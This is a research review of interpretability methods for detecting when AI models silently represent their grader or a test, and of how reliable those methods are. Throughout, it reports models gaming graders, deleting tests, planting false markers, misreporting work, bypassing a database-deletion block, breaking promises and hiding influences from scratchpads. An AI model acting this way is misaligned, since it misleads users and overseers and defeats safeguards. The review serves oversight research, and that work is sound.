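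Karvonen and colleagues applied an oracle to a model trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it, and the oracle revealed both the word and the aim of the game. But the wording of a question can influence an oracle's answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings shifted their own oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction. An oracle asked whether a model is thinking about its grader may answer "yes" just because the question makes that answer plausible. An NLA's mention of grading is somewhat better evidence because no question suggested the topic.

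*Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports disappointing results from outside the original team. Given the activations just before a model answered A or B, the oracle predicted the choice barely better than chance (0.55, where chance is 0.5). When asked for the answer to an arithmetic problem the model was about to solve, it made up numbers. It also answered more readily when it received no activations. It did beat a language model that saw only the same tokens at predicting the next token in a scratchpad (0.38 against 0.30) and the previous one (0.45 against 0.20). The post attributes the poor results more to the training data and methods than to the idea itself. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) also finds faults in the standard training data, and proposes better data and the use of activations from several layers at once.

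### Critics and replies

Šekrst and Geld's criticism of NLAs is the most fundamental: successfully reconstructing an activation from a description shows that the description contains enough information to identify the activation, but not that it is correct. Similarly, a library shelf mark can identify a book without describing its contents.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested this worry on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. The experimenters trained one NLA in the usual way and another from a warm start for which Claude was told to write only false statements. After full training, the second NLA reconstructed activations almost as well as the first, with an FVE of 0.68 against 0.70, but 99.3% of its claims were false. The normally trained NLA also made few true claims. Their share fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end of training.

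One explanation is that a small part of each description accounts for most of the reconstruction. Even the false descriptions usually quoted the final token correctly, and an NLA trained only on the paragraph about that token reached an FVE of 0.67. The rest of the text could then be almost anything without changing the reconstruction much. This is worrying for grader awareness, because remarks about motives and graders might be among the parts that contribute little.

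In the same experiments, when every warm-start description ended with a call for the destruction of Carthage, training removed the sentence from all descriptions within 100 steps. Pointless additions tend to disappear because they take up space that the verbaliser could use for something informative. A persistent theme such as grading is therefore less likely to be just a habit inherited from the warm start. The experimenters also used a small model and a fifth of the usual data, so their NLAs were much less accurate than Anthropic's. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE, 0.61, but made far more true claims. This supports the critics' point that FVE and accuracy can diverge, but also shows that the problem is less severe in a large model.

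Another objection is text inversion. An activation carries information about the words around it, so a verbaliser might recover those words and then comment on them as any reader would. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests this with three versions of one base model, each of which hints at a different secret word. When all three processed identical text, the same verbaliser gave a different answer for each. The text can't explain the difference, so the verbaliser must have read something specific to each model. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, got a similar result by verbalising the difference between the activations of such a model and those of its original version, which revealed the secret word in most cases. Both results are strong evidence that verbalisers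 do more than paraphrase the input, but a single word trained into a model is much easier to detect than a passing consideration about a grader.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) contains the tests closest to the grader question, run on Qwen3-8B, another small open-weight model. Mossing works at Anthropic and helped develop NLAs, so this isn't an outside check, but the results are mixed enough to be useful.

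In one test, researchers looked for knowledge that the model has but doesn't report when asked, such as the native language of an essay's author. Qwen3-8B guessed better from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the essay, under almost every wording of the question. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was far more accurate than Qwen3-8B from the texts alone, which left less for an NLA to add. A similar control for the two training episodes would be to give a capable model only the transcript and ask what the script's author might have had in mind. If it also answered that the false marker was there to fool a checker, the activations would have added little. Anthropic doesn't report trying this.

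Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether the method detects silent fabrication. They set up 62 clerical tasks that the model couldn't complete because required information was missing, and kept the runs in which it reliably invented the missing value without saying so. Descriptions of activations in the invented passage included phrases like "mock license records". On runs without fabrication, the method raised a false alarm about 1% of the time. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to catch a coding agent that misreports its work, but the results varied so much between training runs that the researchers didn't use the test to compare versions of the NLA.

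They also tried to reduce false claims. In a short final phase of training, a judge rewarded descriptions for true claims and penalised false ones, and accuracy improved substantially. When they used the judge this way throughout training, the descriptions became vague instead. They instructed the judge to ignore claims it can't check, giving the model's inner state as an example. So this training makes what an NLA writes about the text more accurate, but its claims about what the model thinks of graders are still unverified.

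### Where the instruments agree

If one instrument is unreliable, the obvious remedy is to compare it with others. Anthropic did so for both models.

| Instrument | What researchers supply | What comes out | Main weakness | Grader awareness in Claude Mythos Preview | Grader awareness in Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive probe | Matched prompts for one concept | A score for each token | Captures other differences between the prompts | No result reported | Higher scores where the NLA indicated it |
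| SAE | Labels, added after training | Strengths of labelled features | Missing features and misleading labels | Not found | Not found |
| NLA verbaliser | Only the activation | A short description | Invented content | Found | Found |

The agreement between probes and the NLA in Claude Mythos 5 is the best evidence so far that grader awareness is more than an artefact of the verbaliser. Anthropic applied both instruments to the same 50 tokens from each transcript, using coding environments where it considered a model judge most open to exploitation. In transcripts that the NLA marked as grader-aware, activations also aligned more strongly with the probes' grading directions. The comparison covers only whether a grader was represented. It doesn't confirm the NLA's distinction between nominal awareness, which only registers a grader, and exploitative awareness, which concerns how to satisfy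 or mislead it. The two instruments also aren't fully independent because they read the same activations, and a transcript full of talk about quality and checking could raise both readings.

The evidence that these readings are reliable is weaker for evaluation awareness. In Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that its probe was noisy and only weakly correlated with the verbaliser, and it was more confident in cases that both flagged. For Claude Mythos 5, it compared probes, the NLA and the model's answer when asked how likely it was that the transcript came from a test. All three measures were higher on tests than on real use and rose when a scenario was more suspicious, but the correlations between them were small. They disagreed most on test scenarios based on real coding sessions, where the probe readings resembled those for ordinary use but the NLA readings did not.

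Anthropic suggests that either evaluation awareness has several aspects and each instrument measures a different one, or some of the measurements are noisy or flawed. A monitoring team would need all the instruments if the first explanation is right, but some of the data it collects may be wrong if the second is. Anthropic's results don't settle which is right. Measurements of grader awareness have been compared less and may have the same problem.

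### From "represented" to "reasoned about"

In April, Anthropic wrote that if the verbaliser's descriptions consistently mention a concept, especially across several tokens, it regards this as "solid evidence that this concept is represented in the model activations". In June, it wrote that it does not treat NLA descriptions as "reliable readouts of the model's internal thoughts". It added that the descriptions by themselves indicate that the model associates its situation with certain concepts, but don't establish that it is reasoning about those concepts or acting on them.

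The two statements are compatible because the April statement is about representation and the June statement is about reasoning. But Anthropic went beyond its own April standard when it described "latent reasoning about being graded" in the two episodes. The June wording is more defensible, and it applies equally to the April episodes.

A model represents a concept if someone can recover the concept from its activations. A prompt that mentions tests or rewards may be enough to produce such a representation. Reasoning about a grader would also require moving from one idea to the next. In the macro episode, the model would have had to go from the idea that a checker looks for macros, to the idea that a false statement might satisfy it, to writing the marker. A verbaliser reads one activation at one layer. As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge, NLAs can't show how representations combine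 across layers or what algorithm a model is carrying out. When descriptions of successive tokens read like a train of thought, the connections may come from the verbaliser's fluent English or from the person reading it.

The mention of a grader may come from the context. In the deleted-test episode, the sentence about reward in the system prompt is an obvious source. In the macro episode, Anthropic quotes no such sentence, but a task that forbids certain tools already suggests that somebody will check the work. The verbaliser for Claude Mythos Preview was a trained copy of an earlier version of that model, so it could also have learned that tasks like these usually come with graders and added the grader on its own. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbaliser could in principle infer things that the activation doesn't contain. They speculate that it has less room to do so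 than someone reading the whole transcript, because it sees only a single activation.

Two examples suggest that context does influence the NLA's descriptions. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked 50 ordinary coding transcripts for evaluation awareness, the NLA flagged two, both simply because they were conversations about designing evaluations. In the June card, Anthropic describes a simulated session about retraining in which Claude Mythos 5 calmly declined to consent and disavowed sabotage, while the NLA described it as "weighing sabotage". Anthropic warns that a conversation framed around autonomy may produce such associations even if the model hasn't adopted them. The same caution applies to a coding task framed around tests and rewards.

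Bazzani and Mossing, however, report that during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, researchers used NLAs to find apparent reasoning about a grader when neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading. The verbaliser therefore wasn't just repeating a word from the prompt, though it may have inferred the grader from the type of task.

Two comparisons would separate these possibilities better. Researchers could run two versions of a model on the same transcript, as with the secret words, and see whether the activation readings still mention graders to the same extent. They could also remove the sentence about reward and read the activations again. Anthropic reports neither comparison for the two episodes.

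A correct description of a thought about a grader wouldn't necessarily show whether the thought affected what the model did. Bazzani and Mossing tested this with multiple-choice questions. The model saw thirty questions in which a mark indicated the right answer, then one in which it indicated a wrong answer. When the model got the last question wrong, a judge had to tell from the NLA's description whether the mark had misled it or whether it would have made the same mistake anyway. Neither longer training nor a better NLA design improved the results beyond an early point. Bazzani and Mossing also cite experiments by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues in which several such tools, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. In a small audit of two publicly released NLAs, jaisood also found that their descriptions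 could identify an influence on the model but didn't indicate whether it had changed the outcome.

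## How often models represent the grader without saying so, and whether it changes what they do

Anthropic's April system card described two episodes but gave no rate. For its June card on Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic counted unwritten grader awareness across many training transcripts. It also ran a kind of causal test that the April card lacked, in which researchers weakened the model's internal representation of being graded and looked at what changed in its output. In July, Højmark and colleagues at the safety organisation Apollo Research and at OpenAI tested causation by changing what a model believed about its grader, instead of intervening on its activations directly.

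### Counting grader awareness in Claude Mythos 5

The June study covers coding environments, which are sets of training tasks and the graders that score them. Anthropic used the environments' prompts and aims to divide them into high-risk and low-risk groups, according to how likely an agent was to exploit a grader that is itself a model. Anthropic doesn't explain the criteria further. In the high-risk group, rewards depend on a model's judgment of how the agent behaves.

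Researchers counted transcripts with unverbalised grader awareness in two passes. For each transcript, they first picked 50 random tokens from the text the model had written, had the NLA describe the activation at each one, and had a judge mark the descriptions that showed grader awareness. A Claude model then read the marked descriptions, the text around those tokens, and a summary of the environment and transcript. It decided whether the transcript contained unverbalised awareness and, if so, whether that awareness was nominal (registering that there is a grader) or exploitative (considering how to satisfy or mislead the grader).

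Some arithmetic shows why one pass would not have been enough. If the NLA mentions a grader at a share *p* of tokens, scattered at random, the chance that 50 sampled tokens include at least one mention is

1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰

In the deleted-test episode, *p* was about 10%, which gives a chance above 99% that the transcript is marked. A verbaliser that falsely reported a grader on only 1% of tokens would still wrongly mark about 40% of transcripts. But the sample would probably miss a real thought that lasted a few tokens in a long transcript. The second pass can remove some false marks, but it can't recover what the first pass missed.

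Nominal and exploitative awareness were both considerably more common in the high-risk environments, and exploitative awareness occurred almost only there. Most awareness was nominal, and the model wrote almost none of it down. Anthropic calls unverbalised grader awareness "prevalent" in some environments but published the rates only as charts.

The contrast between the two groups is more informative than the rates. All the transcripts come from coding tasks, so a verbaliser that added a grader to anything that looked like a coding exercise should have added one in the low-risk group too. The split between nominal and exploitative is less reliable. The model that chose between these labels had read a summary of the environment, and an environment that looked easy to exploit could have biased it towards "exploitative".

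A transcript from elsewhere in the June card illustrates the exploitative kind. Claude Mythos 5 was working as a coding agent in a repository whose history contained the finished solution, and the task did not forbid looking at it. In its scratchpad, the model recognised that the task was graded, decided to match the reference solution and justified the choice as ordinary engineering. At that point the NLA produced "reasoning that must appear as 'good engineering practice' not just 'matching the grader'". The final report mentioned neither the reference nor the history. The model wrote down much of its grader awareness but, if the NLA is right, left out that it represented its own justification as a rationalisation. Anthropic found the transcript by accident, because a probe for boredom had flagged it.

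Anthropic also compared successive snapshots of the model taken during training and found that both nominal and exploitative grader awareness rose in the high-risk environments, though nominal awareness rose more. We would expect this if thinking about the grader helps a model score well, but a model that is getting better at representing its situation in general would probably show some increase too.

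A monitor that read only the scratchpad also raised more flags as training went on, though far fewer than the NLA at every stage. It searched for references to instructions or graders that don't exist in the task, which suggest that the model is imagining a marking scheme. It could therefore miss a written remark about a grader that the task does mention. Part of the gap between the two counts may come from this narrower target rather than from the model not writing about the grader.

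Anthropic ran all these analyses on a version of the model that differs in important ways from the released Claude Mythos 5, and it isn't confident that the growth is representative. It also did not change training in direct response to concerns about grader awareness.

### Other Claude models, and use outside training

Højmark and colleagues cite a figure for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, from Anthropic's May 2026 card. A monitor that reads activations found signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled training episodes, although the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. These signs therefore can't have come from a sentence about reward like the one in the deleted-test episode. The figure can't be compared with the Claude Mythos 5 study because the environments and counting methods were different. Early snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 also speculated in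 writing about what a hypothetical grader probably checked, and tailored their output to it.

The July card for Claude Opus 5 has no comparable rate. Anthropic had an investigator model with access to an NLA examine transcripts, mostly from an early snapshot, that other monitoring had flagged as concerning. Representations of the task as graded topped the list of recurring themes. Because the transcripts were chosen for being concerning, this doesn't show how common such representations are in ordinary work.

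In one example, close to what an office might use a model for, Claude Opus 5 was auditing expenses and noticed that a single receipt fell under several overlapping rules, so adding up the charges would count it twice. It wrote in its scratchpad that it would include both charges and note the overlap. At the same tokens, the NLA produced "maybe the grader is lenient" and "the grader likely won't care", though nobody had mentioned a grader. The final output contained the double-counted total and no note. A reader could have spotted the missing note by comparing the scratchpad with the output, but without the NLA would have taken it for carelessness.

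In September, Anthropic used the same procedure on Claude Mythos 5.1 and again found cases in which the model represented a hidden grader. In one case, the model was giving emotional support in a long simulated conversation, and it behaved well. Anthropic also found that during training the model wrote about graders more often in agentic coding environments than in alignment environments, and about as often as Claude Opus 5 did on matched coding tasks.

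Anthropic found little grader awareness outside training when it examined transcripts of its staff using Claude Mythos 5 for coding. The representation therefore seems to depend on features of training environments that ordinary work mostly lacks.

During internal use, a near-final version of Claude Opus 5 fetched a web page in a way its instructions prohibited. In its scratchpad, the model called the rule "unambiguous", then argued that the rule couldn't mean what it appeared to mean. It didn't tell the user. Anthropic applied an NLA to the transcript, and the resulting descriptions suggested that the model was speculating about how a grader would see the action and had some awareness of being "deceptive" or "dishonest". There was no training grader in this setting, so if this reading is correct, the model had carried a habit from training into real work.

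### Evaluation awareness is a different count

Rates of evaluation awareness can't be used as rates of grader awareness, and they are easy to misread because they depend on what is counted. In Anthropic's audits, an investigator model holds a test conversation and can rewind it to try something else, which produces several branches. Claude Mythos Preview showed evaluation awareness in about 29% of branches but in 7.6% of individual turns. A branch counts if awareness appears anywhere in it, so when branches are of similar length, the share of branches must be at least as high as the share of turns. If each turn had an independent 7.6% chance of showing awareness, 27% of four-turn branches and 33% of five-turn branches would be expected to count. A model that suspects a test in one turn will probably still suspect it in the next, so the real branches are likely to be longer than four or five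 turns.

The newest figures use a different measure. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic now has a judge score each audit transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the activation readings connect the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. The judge gave 6 or more to 43% of transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, a higher share than for the models before it.

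| Model | What the figure counts | Unit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Unverbalised grader awareness | Sampled training episodes | About 5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Evaluation awareness | Branches of audit conversations | About 29% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Evaluation awareness | Turns | 7.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Evaluation awareness connected to a choice | Audit transcripts | 32% |
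| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Evaluation awareness connected to a choice | Audit transcripts | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Evaluation awareness connected to a choice | Audit transcripts | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Evaluation awareness connected to a choice | Audit transcripts | 43% |

Only the last four rows form a series. The figures of 29% and 43% don't show that evaluation awareness rose, because the later one counts only awareness with a visible connection to a choice. That connection is also a judge's opinion, based on reading descriptions of activations next to the transcript. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't report in which direction the awareness changed the model's choices, or by how much. The objection is fair, because a model that becomes more careful when it suspects a test calls for a different response from one that decides the consequences aren't real.

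How often a model mentions a test is also a poor guide to whether it could recognise one. In results that Anthropic reproduces, the UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.8% of runs in one evaluation. But when the institute showed it real transcripts paired with synthetic imitations and asked which was which, it was right 95% of the time, compared with 72% for Claude Opus 4.7. The institute is unsure whether models act on such knowledge without writing it down, though it sees some evidence that they can.

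### Weakening the representation of a grader

If thoughts about the grader influence what a model writes, weakening them should change the output. Anthropic tested this on Claude Mythos 5 with steering. Researchers built three directions by contrasting a plain prompt about an assistant writing code with prompts that added something about grading. One added that the assistant was in training and would be graded, another that it was exploiting its model judge, and the last that it was using a style that explicitly exploits such a judge. They then subtracted a direction from the activations at every layer while the model worked:

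h′ = h − αv

Here *h* is the activation at a layer, *v* is the direction at that layer and α sets the strength. The directions are scaled so that α = 1 corresponds to the average length of an activation in the middle of the model. A parallel experiment on evaluation awareness used the same method with an α of only 0.01. α has to be this small because a large value makes the text incoherent, and any change in behaviour could then be a side effect. The researchers also prepared a control direction from two sentences about a train arriving at a station and leaving it.

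The researchers measured how often Claude Mythos 5, in text addressed to users in high-risk environments, flags minor decisions as judgment calls, advertises its own good conduct (which Anthropic calls "virtue signaling"), and declares that it has followed the user's instructions. Subtracting the grader directions made all three less common. It also lowered the model's reward for behaviour, and the most narrowly targeted direction lowered it most.

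This is better evidence than anything in the April card. It indicates that Claude Mythos 5 does some things partly because it represents a grader, and that those things earn reward. Anthropic considers the effects mostly superficial. It found that steering mainly changed how the model presented its work, while the solutions' content and the approach to implementing them stayed largely the same, although it didn't quantify this. It also saw no egregious increase in misaligned behaviour, and it describes the affected habits as "not even obviously desirable".

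The habits are less trivial for a user, because a statement that the agent followed the instructions looks like information about the work. How often the model made that statement here depended partly on its representation of a grader.

It is also not entirely clear what the researchers weakened. One of the three prompts mentions a style designed to exploit a judge, so subtracting the direction built from it might suppress a showy style directly, rather than by changing any belief about a grader. This objection applies less to the direction built from the plainer prompt about being graded, and subtracting that direction also reduced the habits.

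In another experiment in the same study, researchers rewrote training prompts to look more like real use, with a more realistic user request and parts of the software that surrounds the model in deployment. The three habits became less common and the reward fell, much as they had under steering, but grader awareness, as measured by the NLA, fell only modestly. Something else in the prompts must therefore also encourage the habits, and Anthropic draws the same conclusion.

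Anthropic distinguishes two dangers. The first is that behaviour learned for a grader may not carry over to real use, and the steering results offer some support for this. The second is that a model which learns to think about its grader may become more willing to exploit rules in general. This is the most important open question, and Anthropic reports no direct evidence either way. It suggests steering the model towards grader awareness to see whether it cheats more, but did not run that experiment. It argues indirectly that a general tendency to exploit rules should have appeared in its alignment evaluations, but acknowledges that models can often recognise those evaluations as tests.

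The experiment also didn't measure the sort of behaviour that made the April episodes alarming, such as deleting a broken test or planting a false marker, so we don't know whether a weaker representation of the grader would have stopped it.

### Recognising a violation is not intending it

A model's activations may represent an action as unsafe or deceptive without the model intending to do anything unsafe or deceptive. The steering experiment on Claude Mythos Preview's search for credentials suggests this, because the search became less common whether researchers strengthened or weakened the feature for unsafe code. Perhaps the feature is moderately active when the model considers a risky option and highly active when it refuses one.

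The parallel experiment on evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5 supports the same conclusion. Anthropic ran 200 audit scenarios, chosen because the model tended to write about being tested in them, and subtracted each of three directions related to evaluation awareness. Subtracting one of them, built from descriptions of agents that behave differently when observed, made the model write less about being tested and misbehave more. The model accepted claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify and bypassed approval steps. In the transcripts that changed most, it often still identified the problem in its scratchpad, but went ahead anyway or left it out of its answer. Anthropic suggests that evaluation awareness contributes more to acting on concerns than to noticing them.

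The size of that effect is somewhat doubtful. The other two directions had small or inconsistent effects, and control directions with no relevant meaning also changed the amount of misbehaviour, by amounts Anthropic describes as comparable to the main effect or smaller. The scratchpad observation is more interesting than the averages because it shows a model noticing a problem and failing to act on it within one run.

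An internal representation can also be false. In an agentic task, a policy blocked Claude Opus 5 when it tried to delete rows from a production database. It considered handing the job back to the user, then used a workaround without asking. Anthropic found that the NLA's descriptions just before the action suggested the model believed the user had approved it, when the user had not. The action was unauthorised either way. But if the descriptions are right, the model mistakenly thought it had permission and was not knowingly defying the user, which is a different fault for a developer to correct.

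### Changing what the model believes about the grader

Steering requires access to a model's activations, and a direction may contain more than the concept researchers want. Researchers can instead change what the model believes and watch its behaviour, which can take as little as one added sentence in the prompt. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a coding environment with a planted opportunity to cheat and added the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, while Claude Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a few days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative, but the contrast between the two models is large.

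It isn't clear whether the added line had its effect by making the model expect a penalty for cheating or simply by reminding it that cheating is an issue. Højmark and colleagues had a related problem when they told models in the prompt what a grader preferred. Some models treated the statement as a trap. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 recognised the choice between grader and user as a test and wrote the code the way the user wanted. A model trying to impress an evaluator would behave the same way as one trying to help the user.

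They therefore trained the beliefs into the model. Their method, contrastive synthetic document finetuning, starts with a description of an imaginary world in which a claim is true, such as that OpenAI's code grader rewards double quotation marks. A language model extracts facts from the description and expands them into about 4,600 documents, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers. The model under study then trains on these documents as it once trained on ordinary text. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never how an AI model behaves, so that the model can't just imitate what it read.

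The documents always set two authorities against each other, because a model taught only that the grader likes double quotation marks may conclude that users like them too, and use them for that reason. In early experiments, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a certain coding style, inferred that leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style. One copy of the model therefore learns that the grader prefers style *f* and users prefer the opposite, while another copy learns the reverse. If the first copy uses *f* more than the second, the model is following the grader's preference over the users'.

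Højmark and colleagues express the difference in log-odds:

Δ_f = logit R(G_f, D_¬f) − logit R(G_¬f, D_f), where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p))

R is the share of runs in which the model uses *f*. G_f means that the grader prefers *f*, and D_¬f means that the opposing authority, such as users or the developer, prefers the alternative. Δ is positive if the model follows the grader, negative if it follows the other authority, and zero if it favours neither. Log-odds are useful because percentages can't exceed 100, so a habit that already occurs in 95% of runs can rise by only five points, however strongly the model responds.

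The researchers first tried the method on three models they had trained to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right authority in most cases. The exception was the model trained to please users, which seemed to lean slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations. The researchers attribute this to weak training, which is plausible because the model they started from already favoured the grader.

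### What happened to o3 and to trained reward hackers

Højmark and colleagues mainly studied checkpoints, or copies of a model saved at different points in training, from one training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training.

In the most striking test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The formula can be applied to the rates at which the two copies broke the promise.

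| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points | −0.41 − (−1.15) ≈ 0.75 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 1.90 − (−2.31) ≈ 4.2 |

At the earlier checkpoint, the belief that the grader rewards completion roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise. At the late one, it multiplied them by about 68. (The researchers smooth their rates slightly to avoid infinite values. The table leaves this out, and with about 300 runs per condition it would make little difference.)

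The 87% is close to how often the late checkpoint broke the promise before it read any documents. Telling it that the grader rewards completion therefore changed little, perhaps because it already expected as much. Telling it that the grader rewards honesty changed much more. The model was still following the grader, though, because leadership wanted the task completed in that version. A developer who saw only the 9% could easily mistake the model for an honest one. The pattern also appeared in a different test, where the model could falsify regulatory reports. The two beliefs made little difference there early in training and a large difference late in training.

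The late checkpoint often wrote down its reasons. In one scratchpad it wrote "Would grader mark that as a pass?", called its plan "explicit deception" and carried it out. The experiment therefore doesn't demonstrate hidden reasoning, but it is useful here because its measurement doesn't depend on the model writing anything. On evaluations designed to bring out reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so an overseer who counted only written remarks would have got a lower number.

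Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend for choices with no moral weight, such as the type of quotation mark. They averaged results over 14 coding evaluations and four checkpoints. Whenever the grader was one of the two authorities in conflict, the models' preference for it grew during training. When the conflict was between users, leadership and EU law, preferences changed comparatively little. So the late checkpoints hadn't just become better at absorbing documents about authorities in general.

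The trend was strong on short Python problems and in the promise test, but mixed on exercises in which the model works as an agent in a realistic coding environment. The researchers don't know why. The model may recall the implanted beliefs less often in those exercises, or give less weight to the grader. The evidence is therefore weakest in the setting that most resembles the work of coding agents.

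They also tested models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by altering the test files. On short Python problems, OpenAI's original gpt-oss-120b shifted its use of a certain list-building style towards whatever the grader preferred by an average of 33 percentage points. After training in reward hacking, the shift was 86 points. For Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, the shift rose from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned altering tests, so these models had apparently learned something broader than how to do that. The smaller change in Kimi K2.5 fits Redwood's impression that the training had affected that model less deeply.

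None of these models is a finished product that people use for coding. The o3 checkpoints lacked safety training and came from a single run. Training in which cheating succeeds is deliberately an extreme case. Safety training might reduce the sensitivity to graders. It might instead teach a model that graders reward honesty, which would improve its behaviour without reducing the sensitivity.

The method produces a new model through finetuning, and the researchers assume without a broad check that only the intended beliefs have changed. They had to adjust the documents extensively before the method worked reliably, so a finding of no reward-seeking in an unfamiliar model could mean that the beliefs hadn't taken hold. A more capable model might also notice that someone had implanted the beliefs.

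Højmark and colleagues didn't test any Claude model or read activations. The steering work on Claude Mythos 5 did involve activations, but the behaviour it measured concerned presentation. Researchers could combine the two approaches by implanting opposite beliefs about the grader in a model like Claude Mythos 5 and selecting the runs in which the scratchpad never mentions a grader. They could then check whether the model still broke its promise more often when it believed the grader would approve.

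## Why the scratchpad leaves the grader out

Claude Mythos Preview wrote a good deal in its scratchpad in the two training episodes, including an argument that deleting a test file doesn't count as modifying it. But it never mentioned a grader, although one came up repeatedly in the verbaliser's descriptions. If those descriptions are roughly right, there are four plausible reasons for the gap, and only one involves concealment.

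A model may leave a thought about the grader out of its scratchpad because the thought is too brief to need writing down. Models may also routinely omit things that influence them, including harmless ones. Training may have discouraged certain kinds of text. Or the model may withhold the thought because it expects someone to read what it writes. More than one of these explanations may be true, but each would lead us to expect different behavior.

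| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Brevity | Unwritten thoughts are simple, and plans that take many steps show up in the text |
| Routine omission | Models leave out harmless influences as readily as embarrassing ones, even if no grader has ever read their scratchpads |
| Training pressure | Omission is more common in models and tasks where the scratchpad's wording affected the reward |
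| Withholding | Omission depends on whether the model believes someone reads the scratchpad, and is most common for incriminating content |

### Brevity

A model produces each token in a forward pass, a single run through its layers. What it computes in that pass can influence the next token without appearing as text. Because the number of layers is fixed, long chains of dependent steps are harder to carry out without writing anything down. A model gets around this limit by writing down an intermediate result and reading it back.

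Anthropic relies on this limit in the alignment risk update that accompanied the system card. It has little confidence that any frontier model's scratchpad gives a complete and accurate picture of its reasoning. But it argues that if a topic is missing from the text, the model probably isn't reasoning about that topic in a long sequence of steps.

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested how much 13 models could do without a scratchpad. The models answered questions both directly and after meaningless filler, such as the numbers from 1 to 100. The filler was the same for every question, so it contained nothing about the problem, but it gave the model more room to compute. With filler, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 71.8% to 81.8% on four-digit multiplication and from 45.8% to 57% on nested arithmetic. Some other models,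 including GLM-5, showed no significant gain.

In another test, Claude Opus 4.5 had to give the product of a multiplication, or "N/A" if the product was odd. The filler raised its success on the odd products from 33.5% to 44.5%, but didn't help significantly with a more complicated condition. All these gains are small compared with those from ordinary written reasoning. In one setup with an open-weight model, the filler helped even when the researchers blocked the filler from drawing on the question, so some of the benefit doesn't come from silent work on the problem.

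The thoughts that the verbaliser attributed to Claude Mythos Preview are much simpler than multiplying two four-digit numbers, so a model could easily have them without writing anything. But that doesn't explain why it didn't write them down, because models often write down short and unnecessary thoughts. The late o3 checkpoint, for example, wrote "Would grader mark that as a pass?", which is longer than the verbaliser's "grading will check this".

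### Routine omission

Researchers knew well before Claude Mythos Preview that models leave things out of their scratchpads. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) gave two models multiple-choice questions, some with a hint about the answer in the prompt. A hint could be a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A, or a line of false metadata. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its scratchpad 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%.

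The scratchpads that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't just being concise. Some hints were more incriminating, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, and if models were withholding, they should have mentioned these less often. R1 mentioned them less often, at 19%, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them more often than average, at 41%.

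Anthropic also rewarded a model for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The model learned to follow the hints more than 99% of the time. In most test settings, it admitted this in under 2% of its scratchpads, and it often made up an argument for the wrong answer instead. Training on hard maths and coding problems, with rewards only for correct results, increased how often it mentioned hints, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. Anthropic acknowledges that quizzes with planted hints are artificial and were easy enough for the models to answer without a scratchpad.

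*Do models say what they learn?*, a preliminary study from the same year, is more useful for separating the explanations because its experimenters put no pressure on the wording of the scratchpad. They trained a small open-weight chat model, Qwen-2.5-7B, to judge loan applications. The reward depended on the recommendation and its format, and the "correct" recommendation was always to approve Canadians and reject Americans. After training, the model followed this rule about 99.5% of the time but never gave nationality as a reason. It mentioned nationality in 43.9% of its answers, compared with 42.8% before training, and usually only when summarising the application.

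The scratchpad still affected the decision. For a Canadian applicant, the model wrote that a $1,090 gap between income and expenses was not a major concern, but for an otherwise identical American, it treated the same gap as a high risk. When the experimenters changed the nationality in the prompt but kept the original reasoning, about 85% of recommendations stayed the same, so nationality had influenced the answer largely through the reasoning. Someone reading only one of the scratchpads would have found its argument fairly sensible.

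The experimenters suggest that training can't reinforce a statement that the model never makes. A simplified formula shows the effect. Suppose the model mentions an influence in a share *m* of its runs, with an average reward of R₁ when it does and R₀ when it doesn't. If mentioning it is a single yes-or-no choice, a small training update changes the log-odds of a mention in proportion to

m(1 − m)(R₁ − R₀)

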